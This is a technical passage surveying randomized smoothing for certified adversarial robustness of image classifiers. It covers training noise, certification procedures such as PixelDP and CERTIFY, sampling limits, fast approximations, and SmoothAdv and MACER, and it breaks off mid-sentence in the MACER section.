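
### Small noise as a penalty on sensitivity

For networks that aren't linear, there is an older account of what noise does to training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded the network's output around the clean input in powers of the noise. The terms proportional to the noise average out to zero, and the squared terms leave something extra in the loss. (Liu and colleagues used a similar expansion to justify their self-ensemble.)

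This extra part contains second derivatives of the network's output, which can be negative, so minimising it directly isn't safe. Bishop showed that, given plenty of data and a network flexible enough to represent the best answer, the second-derivative terms vanish, to this order in the noise, at the function that minimises the total loss. This leaves a penalty on first derivatives, which measure how quickly the output changes with the input. For squared error, this penalty is Tikhonov regularization.

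For cross-entropy with two classes, let $F$ be the score of one class and $a$ the difference between the two raw outputs. Bishop's result then becomes

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\|\nabla F\|^2}{F(1-F)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,F(1-F)\,\|\nabla a\|^2$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the input. The link to the input margin comes from a rough estimate. Near an image, the distance to the boundary is about $|a|/\|\nabla a\|$, since $a$ has to fall to zero for the prediction to change. If training makes $\|\nabla a\|$ smaller while keeping $|a|$ the same, the boundary moves away.

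The factor $F(1-F)$ is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and only 0.0099 for a score of 0.99, so the penalty nearly disappears once the network's score on the clean image is close to 1.

All this holds only for small noise, as Bishop stresses, and the noise in randomized smoothing is not small. For the linear classifier at a distance of 2σ from the boundary, with the best weights, the expansion gives a loss of 0.003 (the clean loss plus the penalty), but the true one-draw loss is 0.060, twenty times higher. Nearly all of that loss comes from the few noisy copies that land near or beyond the boundary, and derivatives taken at the clean image contain almost no information about those copies. The expansion is useful for finding the direction in which noise pushes, but I wouldn't use it to predict a certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$.

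Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the effect without assuming that the noise is small. They say the network learns a blurred version of the original target, averaged over the noise around each point. For many kinds of noise, this is roughly the same as a smoothing penalty. They also note that training needs many more presentations of the examples to average over the noise.

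### Where a lower loss does not mean a larger radius

The one-draw loss and the certified radius can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose there are two classes, and compare these two networks on the same image:

| Scores for the correct class | One-draw loss | Vote share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 on every draw | 0.598 | 1 | unlimited |
| 0.99 on 90% of draws, 0.01 on the rest | 0.470 | 0.9 | 1.28σ |

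The network with the lower loss has the smaller radius because cross-entropy falls as confidence in the correct class rises, while the hard vote counts only which class is predicted. Both losses are above 0.347, so both networks are consistent with the bound.

The unanimous vote is an idealisation. Gaussian noise can reach any point, so, as Cohen and colleagues note, a class can win every draw only if the base classifier predicts it almost everywhere. But the comparison doesn't depend on unanimity. If the first network misclassified one draw in a million, its loss would hardly change and its radius would still be 4.75σ.

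A second problem appears when the network is already doing well. Suppose it scores 0.99 on the draws it gets right and 0.01 on the draws it gets wrong. Each 1% of draws that training corrects then lowers the loss by the same amount, wherever the vote share starts. The radius behaves very differently:

| Change in vote share | Fall in one-draw loss | Gain in radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 to 0.609 | 0.041 | 0.02σ |
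| 0.990 to 0.999 | 0.041 | 0.76σ |

The two improvements lower the loss by the same amount, but the second adds over thirty times as much radius. If the wrong draws score just under 1/2 instead of 0.01, the second improvement lowers the loss by only about 0.006 but still adds 0.76σ to the radius.

Sampling makes this worse because training rarely includes the noise draws that limit the radius. In a run of 150 epochs, an image with a vote share of 0.99 would produce only one or two misclassified draws. At 0.999, there is an 86% chance that it would produce none. Training can still improve predictions on such an image, because correct draws with middling scores also contribute to the gradient, and so do similar images.

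How much these problems matter in practice depends on how real networks' scores vary under noise. A network whose scores are mostly close to 0 or 1 is very unlike the first network in the comparison, but it can easily have the second problem.

### Smoothing shrinks some regions and training noise expands them

Besides affecting individual images, smoothing changes the shape of the region that each class occupies. Mohapatra and colleagues found that this has a drawback that average accuracy does not show.

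If a class's region is a ball, a point on its surface has less than half of its noisy copies inside, because the surface curves away from it. In a two-class problem, the smoothed classifier assigns that point to the other class, so the smoothed region is smaller than the original. With enough noise, it assigns even the centre to the other class, and the region vanishes. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that no point in a region of radius $R$ can be certified once $\sigma$ exceeds $R\sqrt{2/d}$, where $d$ is now the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 and $\sigma = 0.5$, this rules out certifying any point in a region that fits in a ball of radius 19.6.

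A similar result has been proved for unbounded regions that fit inside a cone. In a two-class problem, smoothing shrinks every such region along the cone's axis unless it is a half-space, the region of a linear classifier. The linear case therefore makes smoothing look slightly better than it is, because smoothing leaves a flat boundary unchanged.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all valid images fit in a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}/2$, so a class region confined to valid images can't be certified at all for $\sigma$ above about 0.71. Cohen and colleagues certified a good share of CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma = 1$ because their networks trained on noisy images, most of which lie well outside the valid range, and learned class regions that extend out there.

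Training noise can therefore counteract the shrinkage. Mohapatra and colleagues took networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained without noise and smoothed them at $\sigma = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98% on the best class and zero on more than three quarters of the classes. With training noise, the results were much more even, but the gap between the worst and best classes still widened up to $\sigma = 1$. It narrowed at higher noise, where the best class lost accuracy faster than the worst:

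| Training and prediction noise | Worst class | Best class | ACR | Mean radius on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

At $\sigma = 1$ in one of their runs, the smoothed classifier got 68% of ships and 22% of cats right. The last column keeps rising because it leaves out the images the classifier gets wrong.

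Mohapatra and colleagues argue that the expansion from training noise and the shrinkage from smoothing don't cancel exactly, because the two stages have different objectives. The difference goes beyond the Jensen gap between the two losses. A small example, adapted from one of theirs, makes the point. Put the data on a line. Half of it belongs to class A and sits at 0. The other half belongs to class B, with 40% of all the data at −1 and 10% at 3. Smooth with $\sigma = 3$, and compare base classifiers that are each the best possible for their level of training noise:

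| Training noise | Region where the base classifier predicts A | A's vote share at −1 | A's vote share at 0 | A's vote share at 3 | Smoothed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 2 | −1.29 to 3.13 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 100% |
| 3 | −1.91 to 4.48 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 50% |

Without training noise, A's region is too narrow for A to win the vote anywhere, so the smoothed classifier predicts B for everything. When the training noise equals the prediction noise, A's region expands so much that the smoothed classifier predicts A for everything. With training noise between these two levels, it classifies everything correctly.

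The base classifier in the bottom row is the best possible one for classifying a single noisy copy at $\sigma = 3$, so more data, a bigger network or better optimisation would not help. It is the wrong classifier to take a vote over. The example proves that this mismatch can happen, but it doesn't show that the mismatch is common, because the noise is very heavy compared with the distances between the points.

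### Should the training noise equal the prediction noise?

Practitioners usually train and predict with the same noise level $\sigma$. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) ask when training noise helps and whether the two levels should match. They study two-class problems and assume that training finds the best possible classifier for the data it gets. They measure the smoothed classifier's error without an attacker.

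Their results depend on what they call the interference distance, which is roughly how far apart the separate regions of one class are. They prove three things:

- For some data with a large interference distance, training noise only increases the error. The proof uses ball-shaped regions too far apart to affect one another. Training noise shrinks each ball, and smoothing then shrinks it again.
- For any data confined to a bounded area, there is an upper limit on the extra error that smoothing causes, and this limit rises with both the training noise and the prediction noise. Without further assumptions about the data, one therefore can't promise any benefit from training noise.
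- For some data with a small interference distance, training noise reduces the error.

The benefit is easiest to see on a line with evenly spread data, where class 1 runs from 0 to 1 and from 1.2 to 2.2, and class 0 is everywhere else. If a classifier that matches these labels is smoothed with uniform noise over a window 4.2 wide, class 1 loses the vote everywhere, because its total length of 2 is less than half of the window. With training noise that is uniform over a window 1 wide, most of the noisy training points in the gap between the stretches come from class 1, so the base classifier assigns the gap to class 1. Class 1 then covers a length of 2.2, which is more than half of the larger window, and it wins the vote from 0 to 2.2. The only remaining errors are in the gap. If the two stretches were 3 apart, the same training noise couldn't fill the gap and wouldn't help.

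Pal and Sulam also trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with many levels of noise, and smoothed each network at several levels. Some training noise always helped, but the best amount was not generally the same as the prediction noise. They suggest that real images have a small interference distance. This conjecture is reasonable, but they had no efficient way to measure the distance in real data, and their evidence is mainly that training noise helps.

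A simpler explanation is that training on clean images gives the network no noisy examples to learn from. Pal and Sulam's theory leaves this out because it assumes that clean training gives the right answer everywhere, even at points that don't resemble any real image.

Their derivation also has a flaw. To work out what a noise-trained network learns, they average the clean answer over the noise distribution, as if seeing the noisy input didn't change how likely each noise value is. But a noisy input is more likely to have come from a common image than from a rare one, so the average should take the density of the data into account. The formula is correct for evenly spread data, away from the edges, so examples of both kinds exist. Photographs are very unevenly spread, however, and it's unclear how much of the theory carries over to them.

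The finding that the best training and prediction noise levels need not be equal can be consistent with the results of Cohen and colleagues, even though they got lower certified accuracy at a prediction noise of 0.5 whenever the training noise was different. The most important reason is that they measured certified accuracy, while Pal and Sulam measured ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues also tested only one level of prediction noise, and the theorem doesn't imply that the best levels are far apart.

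In the example with classes A and B, the better training noise level depends on how accuracy is measured. Training noise of 2 gave 100% ordinary accuracy, but every vote was close and the certified radii were only 0.13, 0.35 and 0.45, so certified accuracy at radius 1 was zero. Training noise of 3 gave only 50% ordinary accuracy, but the correctly classified point had a radius of 1.32, so certified accuracy at radius 1 was still 50%. For certified accuracy, the direct evidence favours starting with equal noise levels in training and certification, and erring towards too much training noise rather than too little.

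### Margins at training points and at test points

The bound from loss to radius holds for any image whose one-draw loss is known, including a test image. But training lowers the loss only on the training images, and a model can have wide margins around those images and still predict poorly elsewhere.

If two training images with different labels are a distance $D$ apart, a classifier with a flat boundary halfway between them has a certified radius of $D/2$ at both. It would have the same radius if the labels were random. With $D = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the boundary is ten standard deviations from each image, so noisy copies practically never cross it and the one-draw loss can be almost zero. We therefore can't tell from the radius or the loss at these images whether the classifier has learned anything useful about cats or ships.

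Noise makes this kind of memorising harder when it is large compared with the distances between images. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) models a noise-trained classifier as a weighted vote among the training images. Each image votes for its own label, with a weight equal to the noise density at the point being classified. An image keeps its label as long as its own vote outweighs the combined votes of images with other labels.

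They prove that there is a critical noise level for any given set of training images. Below it, the classifier can fit every possible labelling of the images. Above it, some labellings become impossible, starting with those in which one image has a different label from all its neighbours. For Gaussian noise, the critical level is where, for some image,

$$\sum_{x' \ne x} e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2} = 1$$

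In a training set of 50,000 images, an image at the same distance $D$ from all the others could be misclassified once $\sigma$ exceeded about $D/4.65$. A real network isn't a weighted vote of this kind, but the model shows why the limit depends on the spacing of the images as well as on the noise.

If the lost labellings include the correct one, the classifier can't fit even its training set. Otherwise, training has fewer wrong labellings to choose from. Gao and colleagues, whose experiments included randomly labelled data, found that training accuracy moved closer to test accuracy as the noise increased, while test accuracy on natural images fell. Heavy noise therefore makes the margins at training points a more reliable guide to those at test points, partly because it lowers the training margins.

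## Averaging and certifying at test time

The radius formula of Cohen and colleagues holds no matter how the base classifier was trained. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that PixelDP's certificates likewise depend only on the noise at prediction time and the constraint on any layer before the noise.

The mismatch between one-draw training and averaged prediction can shrink the certified radius, but it can't make the certificate false. If the trained network's predictions disagree across noise draws, the measured vote share is low, and the procedure returns a small radius or abstains. The radius can be too large only if the sample is unlucky, and the confidence level limits how often that happens.

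A smoothed classifier can mistake a cat for a dog and still have a large certified radius around that image, because a certificate covers only the stability of a prediction. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions.

### PixelDP: bounds around averaged scores

PixelDP predicts with a soft average. To certify one image, Lecuyer and colleagues do the following:

1. Run the network $n$ times on the image, with a fresh noise draw each time, and average the scores of each class.
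2. Put an interval around each average to allow for sampling error.
3. Check whether the top class would stay ahead after a perturbation of a given size, even if its true average is at the bottom of its interval and every other class is at the top of its own.

The intervals can come from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each score lies between 0 and 1. With $K$ classes and confidence $\eta$, all the true averages lie within

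$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K}{1-\eta}}$$

of their estimates. The factor $2K$ is there because the upper and lower bounds for all $K$ classes have to hold at once, so they share the allowed failure probability. With 10 classes, 95% confidence and 300 draws, the expression is $\sqrt{\ln(400)/600}$, or about 0.10. The top two averages must then differ by more than 0.20 for PixelDP to certify anything at all. Halving the width of the intervals takes four times as many draws. Lecuyer and colleagues also allow a different inequality, the empirical Bernstein bound, which gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little between draws.

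The check in step 3 comes from differential privacy, a theory developed to limit how much one person's record can affect the output of a database. For Gaussian noise, it guarantees that a small enough change to the image multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^k$, apart from a small extra amount $\tau$. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the same limit applies to average scores. If the top class starts with average $a$, it keeps at least $(a-\tau)/e^k$, and a class that starts with average $b$ reaches at most $e^k b + \tau$. The top class stays ahead if

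$$a > e^{2k}\,b + (1+e^k)\,\tau$$

and the certificate then covers perturbations up to length $k\sigma/\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\tau)}$, for $k$ up to 1.

Suppose the estimated averages are 0.90 for the top class and 0.04 for the runner-up. With 300 draws, the check uses 0.80 and 0.14. At $\tau = 0.05$, the condition holds up to $k = 0.76$, which gives a radius of $0.30\sigma$. The later formula of Cohen and colleagues, which is also valid for averaged scores, gives a radius of $0.96\sigma$ for the same 0.80 and 0.14. PixelDP's certificate is correct but less than a third as large, entirely because of the mathematics, since the network and the draws are the same.

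On the CIFAR-10 network, 300 draws took 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single run. On ImageNet, PixelDP reached 59% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.09. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest acting only on certified predictions and passing the others to a person. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of predictions had a certified radius above 0.05, and 93.9% of those predictions were correct.

An attacker can try to exploit the remaining failure probability by resubmitting the same doctored image until an unlucky sample certifies it. Controlling the source of the random numbers would also work.

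### CERTIFY and PREDICT

Cohen and colleagues count votes instead of averaging scores. Their certification procedure, CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
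4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh draws because the class that wins a sample tends to be overrepresented in it. If the first 100 draws give the wrong class, its share of the next 100,000 will normally be below half, and CERTIFY will abstain rather than issue a false certificate.

The lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact bound for yes-or-no counts. It is the true share at which a count at least this high would occur only 0.1% of the time. The procedure assumes that all the remaining votes go to the runner-up instead of estimating its share. Cohen and colleagues found that this is often nearly true, so the assumption makes little difference.

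When only the class is needed, a second procedure called PREDICT is much cheaper. It takes $n$ draws, compares the two highest counts, and abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them. These are the results on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$:

| Draws | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

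Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 removed most of the abstentions but added more wrong answers than right ones. So for plain prediction, 100 draws are nearly as good as 10,000.

In 2019, a 100-draw prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and a full certificate took 110 seconds. A certificate on CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds on a single graphics card. Newer hardware is faster, but the ratio of certification time to prediction time still depends on the number of draws.

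An attacker can often make PREDICT abstain by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, but PREDICT estimates the vote from a limited sample of noise, which is often too small to identify the winning class. The certificate doesn't rule this out because it applies to the exact vote over all noise.

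Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so a certified accuracy computed from many of them tends to be slightly too high. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction but leave it out of their main results. For 500 test images at 99.9% confidence, it lowers the certified accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Why the radius formula holds

For two classes, the proof considers the worst-case base classifier under a given perturbation of length $r$. It assumes only that the classifier predicts class A for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies centred on $x$.

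The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud of copies by $r$, which makes some places more likely and others less likely. For a place that is $t$ standard deviations from $x$ in the direction of the perturbation, the probability density is multiplied by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{t\,r}{\sigma} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

When $r = \sigma$, the density falls to 22% of its original value one standard deviation behind $x$ and rises to 4.5 times its original value two standard deviations ahead. Position perpendicular to the shift doesn't affect these ratios.

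Class A loses the most votes if its region consists of the places where the perturbation reduces the noise density by the largest factor. These are all the places behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, so the worst case is a linear classifier. Any other region with the same initial vote share replaces some places behind the boundary with equally probable places beyond it. The replacements are more probable after the perturbation than the places they replaced, so class A would end up with more votes than in the linear case. In statistics, this argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

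In the worst case, the boundary starts $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The perturbation brings the centre closer by $r/\sigma$, so class A keeps the share

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This is more than half exactly when $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The real network can't do worse than the worst case, so the radius holds for it too. Using a lower bound in place of $p_A$ is safe because a higher true share would only make the radius larger.

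The argument allows a different worst-case classifier for each direction of attack. A real network is one fixed function, and one flat boundary can't be perpendicular to every direction, so the averaged prediction often stays the same beyond the certified radius.

### How the number of draws limits the radius

With a finite sample, the lower bound is always below the observed vote share, and near the top of the scale even a small shortfall takes a lot off the radius. These are the radii that CERTIFY returns at 99.9% confidence:

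| Draws in the second step | 99% of votes agree | All votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |
| No sampling error | 2.33σ | unlimited |

For an image with 99% agreement, 100,000 draws recover nearly all of the true radius, and 10,000 aren't much worse. For an image with complete agreement, the number of draws determines the certified radius. After $n$ unanimous votes, the best lower bound on the top class's probability at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$. With 100,000 draws that is about 0.99993, which caps the radius near $3.81\sigma$ however robust the classifier is. A radius of $4\sigma$ would take about 218,000 unanimous draws, and $5\sigma$ about 24 million.

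The cap explains why graphs of certified accuracy fall gradually and then drop straight to zero. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the cap is 0.95, so no image can have a certified radius of 1. The zero that Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at that radius is therefore not evidence that the classifier is fragile there. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the cap is 1.91, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.

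The number of draws also matters when the vote is close. With 100 draws in the second step, the candidate needs at least 66 votes to avoid abstention, but with 100,000 draws it needs only about 50.5% of the vote.

These limits affect any comparison of training methods. If one method raises an image's vote share from 0.9999 to 0.999999, the true radius grows from $3.72\sigma$ to $4.75\sigma$, but the radius CERTIFY computes from 100,000 draws will barely reflect the increase.

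### Hard votes and soft averages

A hard vote and a soft average over the same draws can give different radii as well as different classes. With two classes, if the network gives the correct class a score of 0.6 on every draw, the vote is unanimous and the hard radius is limited only by sampling. The average score is 0.6, so the soft radius is $0.25\sigma$. If the network gives that class a score of 1 on 80% of draws and 0.45 on the rest, the vote share is 0.80 and the hard radius is $0.84\sigma$. The average score is 0.89, so the soft radius is $1.23\sigma$.

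Neither form is always better, and each certificate is valid only for its own classifier. A system that certifies by vote but predicts the class with the highest average score has no guarantee for its predictions.

The two forms also need different confidence bounds, and hard votes are appealing partly because they are easier to bound tightly. The Clopper–Pearson bound works for votes but not for scores between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality works for scores, but it doesn't account for how little they vary when the average is close to 1. With 100,000 draws and 99.9% confidence, it subtracts about 0.006 from the average. Even if every score were exactly 1, the certified radius would be only $2.52\sigma$, compared with $3.81\sigma$ for a unanimous vote. A Bernstein bound recovers some of the lost radius.

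Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared hard votes with soft averages under attack on CIFAR-10, without certificates. One network trained on adversarial examples kept 58.56% accuracy with hard votes and 58.32% with soft averages. The gap is about the size of the variation between runs, but they saw it across networks and attacks and think it is real. They suggest that attackers can make better use of the extra information in soft scores. Either way, the gap is too small to matter much in choosing between the two.

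### Draws used by the attacker and draws used for prediction

A system that averages over random draws is still slightly random. An attacker computes a perturbation with one set of draws, and the system classifies the result with another. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022), Däubener and Fischer worked out how this affects robustness against actual attacks for networks that average their outputs, as PixelDP does.

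For a network whose outputs are linear in the input, the distance to the boundary in the direction of the attack is

$$\frac{\text{gap between the two classes' outputs}}{\text{length of the gap's gradient} \times \cos(\text{angle})}$$

where the angle is between the attacker's direction and the best possible direction for the draws used in prediction. An attacker who averages over more draws gets a less noisy direction and a smaller angle, so a shorter perturbation is enough. With more prediction draws, the angle also shrinks, but so does the averaged gradient, because random parts that differ between draws cancel. On average, these two effects offset each other exactly in the denominator.

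The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. In every network that Däubener and Fischer tested, attacks became stronger as the attacker used more draws. The table below shows the results when they varied the number of prediction draws and kept the attack at 100 draws. The first two networks classify small images of clothing, and the third classifies CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean accuracy, 1 draw | Clean accuracy, 100 draws | Under attack, 1 draw | Under attack, 100 draws |
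|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Random weights | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Dropout | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The network with random weights is an exception, since its accuracy under attack rose by about three points. Its clean accuracy rose by more than six, so it may simply have been making fewer mistakes overall. The main experiments use a one-step attack, and a stronger attack would lower all the figures in the last two columns.

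More prediction draws can therefore increase the certified radius without making the classifier harder to attack. They estimate the same vote share more precisely, so more of the robustness that training produced can be certified. When robustness is evaluated by attack, the attacker also needs to average over many draws, or noisy gradients will make the classifier look more robust than it is. For this reason, Lecuyer and colleagues averaged over 20 draws at every step when they attacked PixelDP.

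### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Two methods from 2026 are designed to avoid running the network thousands of times per image. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, runs the network once on the clean image and computes how the last hidden layer would respond to small changes in the pixels. It treats this response as linear to approximate the distribution of the raw outputs under noise as a Gaussian, which it converts into a Dirichlet distribution over sets of scores that add up to 1. It then draws 100,000 sets of scores from the Dirichlet distribution, each requiring far less computation than a network run. Finally, it counts how often the top class wins and uses a lower bound on that share in the usual radius formula.

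On CIFAR-10 this took 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8, and on ImageNet 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, it cut the time for one network from 690.9 seconds to 1.4, a 494-fold speedup.

The method does not preserve the formal guarantee, although Lin and colleagues say it does. The radius formula requires the network's real vote share under noise, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. They prove a limit on the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the Gaussian approximation when the outputs vary little, but they never subtract this difference from the vote share. The limit also leaves out the error from treating the network as linear, which could be very large because a typical noise draw on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 28.

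Their own results show the problem. This is certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real draws, training without noise | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Real draws, training with noise | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, training without noise | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

A radius of 0.5 at this noise level requires a true vote share of at least 84%. With 100,000 real draws, CERTIFY would almost always detect a majority that large. Yet for networks trained without noise, real sampling certifies only 4.8% of images correctly, even at a radius of 0.25. If the top and bottom rows use the same network, as the set-up suggests, the certificates at radius 0.5 must be false for at least three quarters of the test images. The method may still be useful as a quick estimate for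 networks trained with noise, where the approximation could be better, but its radii are not certificates for the smoothed classifier.

### RRISE

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. It first runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of each training image and records the votes. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and *RRISE* trains only its final part to reproduce the recorded vote shares. After that, one run of the surrogate replaces 10,000 runs of the base classifier.

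The surrogate can overestimate a vote share, so Park and colleagues add a step called conformal calibration. On a separate set of images, they use real noise draws to measure how far the surrogate's predictions exceed a lower bound on the true share. They choose an offset large enough to cover most of these errors and subtract it from every later prediction before computing the radius.

On four image datasets, the share of images that the method classified correctly with a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share with real sampling. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 70.26% and real sampling 70.88%. Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so the method uses less in total than taking 10,000 draws per image only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

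RRISE has a formal guarantee, but it is weaker than CERTIFY's in several ways. The main experiments allow a failure rate of 25%, compared with the usual 0.1%. The sampling method in the comparison is also allowed 25%, so the comparison is fair. RRISE's rate is an average over all images, including those that get no certificate, so the rate among certified images could be higher. CERTIFY's failure probability applies to each image individually and comes only from the noise draws, whereas RRISE's surrogate may overestimate on the same kind of image every time.

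The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, which an attacker's images do not. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, but the answer comes from the surrogate. If an attacker changes an image within the radius before the system receives it, the smoothed classifier would still give the right answer, but the surrogate has no such guarantee. Park and colleagues prove only that the two are likely to agree on ordinary images where the calibrated radius is positive.

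A less ambitious way to save time is to keep the real draws and stop early. The comparison by Lin and colleagues includes one such method, by Voracek, which updates a confidence bound as the votes come in. The bound is valid whenever sampling stops. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise, stopping early cut certification time from 9.8 seconds with the full sample to 1.2 seconds, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41.4% to 40.9%. The guarantee still applies to each image separately.

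## Averaging scores over many draws during training

Certification only measures how much a network's predictions agree across noise draws, so any increase in agreement has to come from training. SmoothAdv (2019) and MACER (2020) try to increase it by averaging the network's scores over several draws within each training step. SmoothAdv uses the average to find difficult training images, while MACER includes it in the loss.

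### SmoothAdv

SmoothAdv is a form of adversarial training, in which each step searches for a perturbation that fools the current network and then trains on the perturbed image. Salman and colleagues search for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, a training step goes as follows:

1. Take $m$ noise draws $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_m$ and keep them for the whole step.
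2. Add each draw to the current version of the image, average the $m$ scores of the correct class, and find the change in the pixels that lowers this average fastest.
3. Move the image a short way in that direction. If it is now further than a set distance $r$ from $x$, pull it back to that distance. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times.
4. Add the same $m$ draws to the final image $\hat x$, and update the weights to reduce the mean cross-entropy over the $m$ noisy copies.

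In symbols, the search looks for

$$\hat x = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x'+\varepsilon_i)\Big)$$

and the weight update then reduces

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m -\log F_y(\hat x+\varepsilon_i).$$

SmoothAdv averages the scores over noise draws when searching for an adversarial example, and the losses when updating the model. If the attack radius $r$ is zero, SmoothAdv is ordinary noise training with several draws per image.

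Averaging the scores makes the search more effective because the noisy copies that are still classified correctly influence it most. A search that raised the mean loss would be influenced mostly by copies that are already misclassified.

Salman and colleagues say that reusing the draws keeps the search stable. They also raise $r$ from zero over the first ten epochs, so the network isn't trained on full-strength attacks before it has learned anything.

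They considered an attack that doesn't need the network's gradient. The gradient of the average score equals the mean of $\varepsilon\,F_y(x'+\varepsilon)/\sigma^2$ over the noise, so it can be estimated without bias from scores alone, or even from hard votes. The attack was weak in practice, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

Compared with one-draw training, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1, using each method's best model at each radius. The votes were also more decisive. With the models that did best at radius 1, CERTIFY abstained on 5.8% of images after SmoothAdv training and 29.5% after one-draw training.

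### How many draws SmoothAdv needs

Salman and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with $m$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 8 noise draws. For each $m$, they plotted the best certified accuracy at every radius among networks with different noise levels, search distances and numbers of search steps. Networks trained with more draws "tend to have higher certified accuracies".

This is fairly weak evidence for many draws. The comparison takes the best of a large set of networks at each radius, so it doesn't isolate the effect of $m$. Increasing $m$ also gives the search a better estimate of the average score and gives the weight update more noisy copies to learn from.

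Other results suggest that the number of draws matters less than the search. All of the ImageNet networks used $m = 1$, so neither half of the training step averaged over draws. Their certified accuracy was 56% at radius 0.5 and 28% at radius 2, compared with 49% and 19% for one-draw training without the search.

With $m = 1$, the search attacks the base classifier on one noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues found that searching with the noise already added gave better certificates than attacking the base classifier on the clean image and adding noise afterwards, even with one draw and two search steps.

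The CIFAR-10 networks with the highest ACR don't always use many draws either. Zhai and colleagues picked the best released SmoothAdv network at each noise level. At $\sigma = 0.25$ it used eight draws and a search distance of 1, but at $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$ it used two draws and a search distance of 2. Jeong and Shin tested an eight-draw network with a search distance of 1 at $\sigma = 1$. Its ACR was 0.682, while the best released network reached 0.785. The search distance probably explains more of that difference than the number of draws does.

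### MACER

MACER has no search. Zhai and colleagues wanted to increase the certified radius directly, which means computing something like a certificate inside the training step:

1. Take $k$ noise draws for each image, run the network on each noisy copy, and average the scores of every class. Call the averages $\hat z_c$.
2. Compute the cross-entropy of the average, $-\log \hat z_y$.
3. If the correct class has the highest average, compute a soft certified radius from it and the runner-up's average $\hat z_{b}$:

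$$\hat R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat z_y) - \Phi^{-1}(\hat z_{b})\Big)$$

4. Add a penalty if this radius is below a target, and update the weights to reduce the total:

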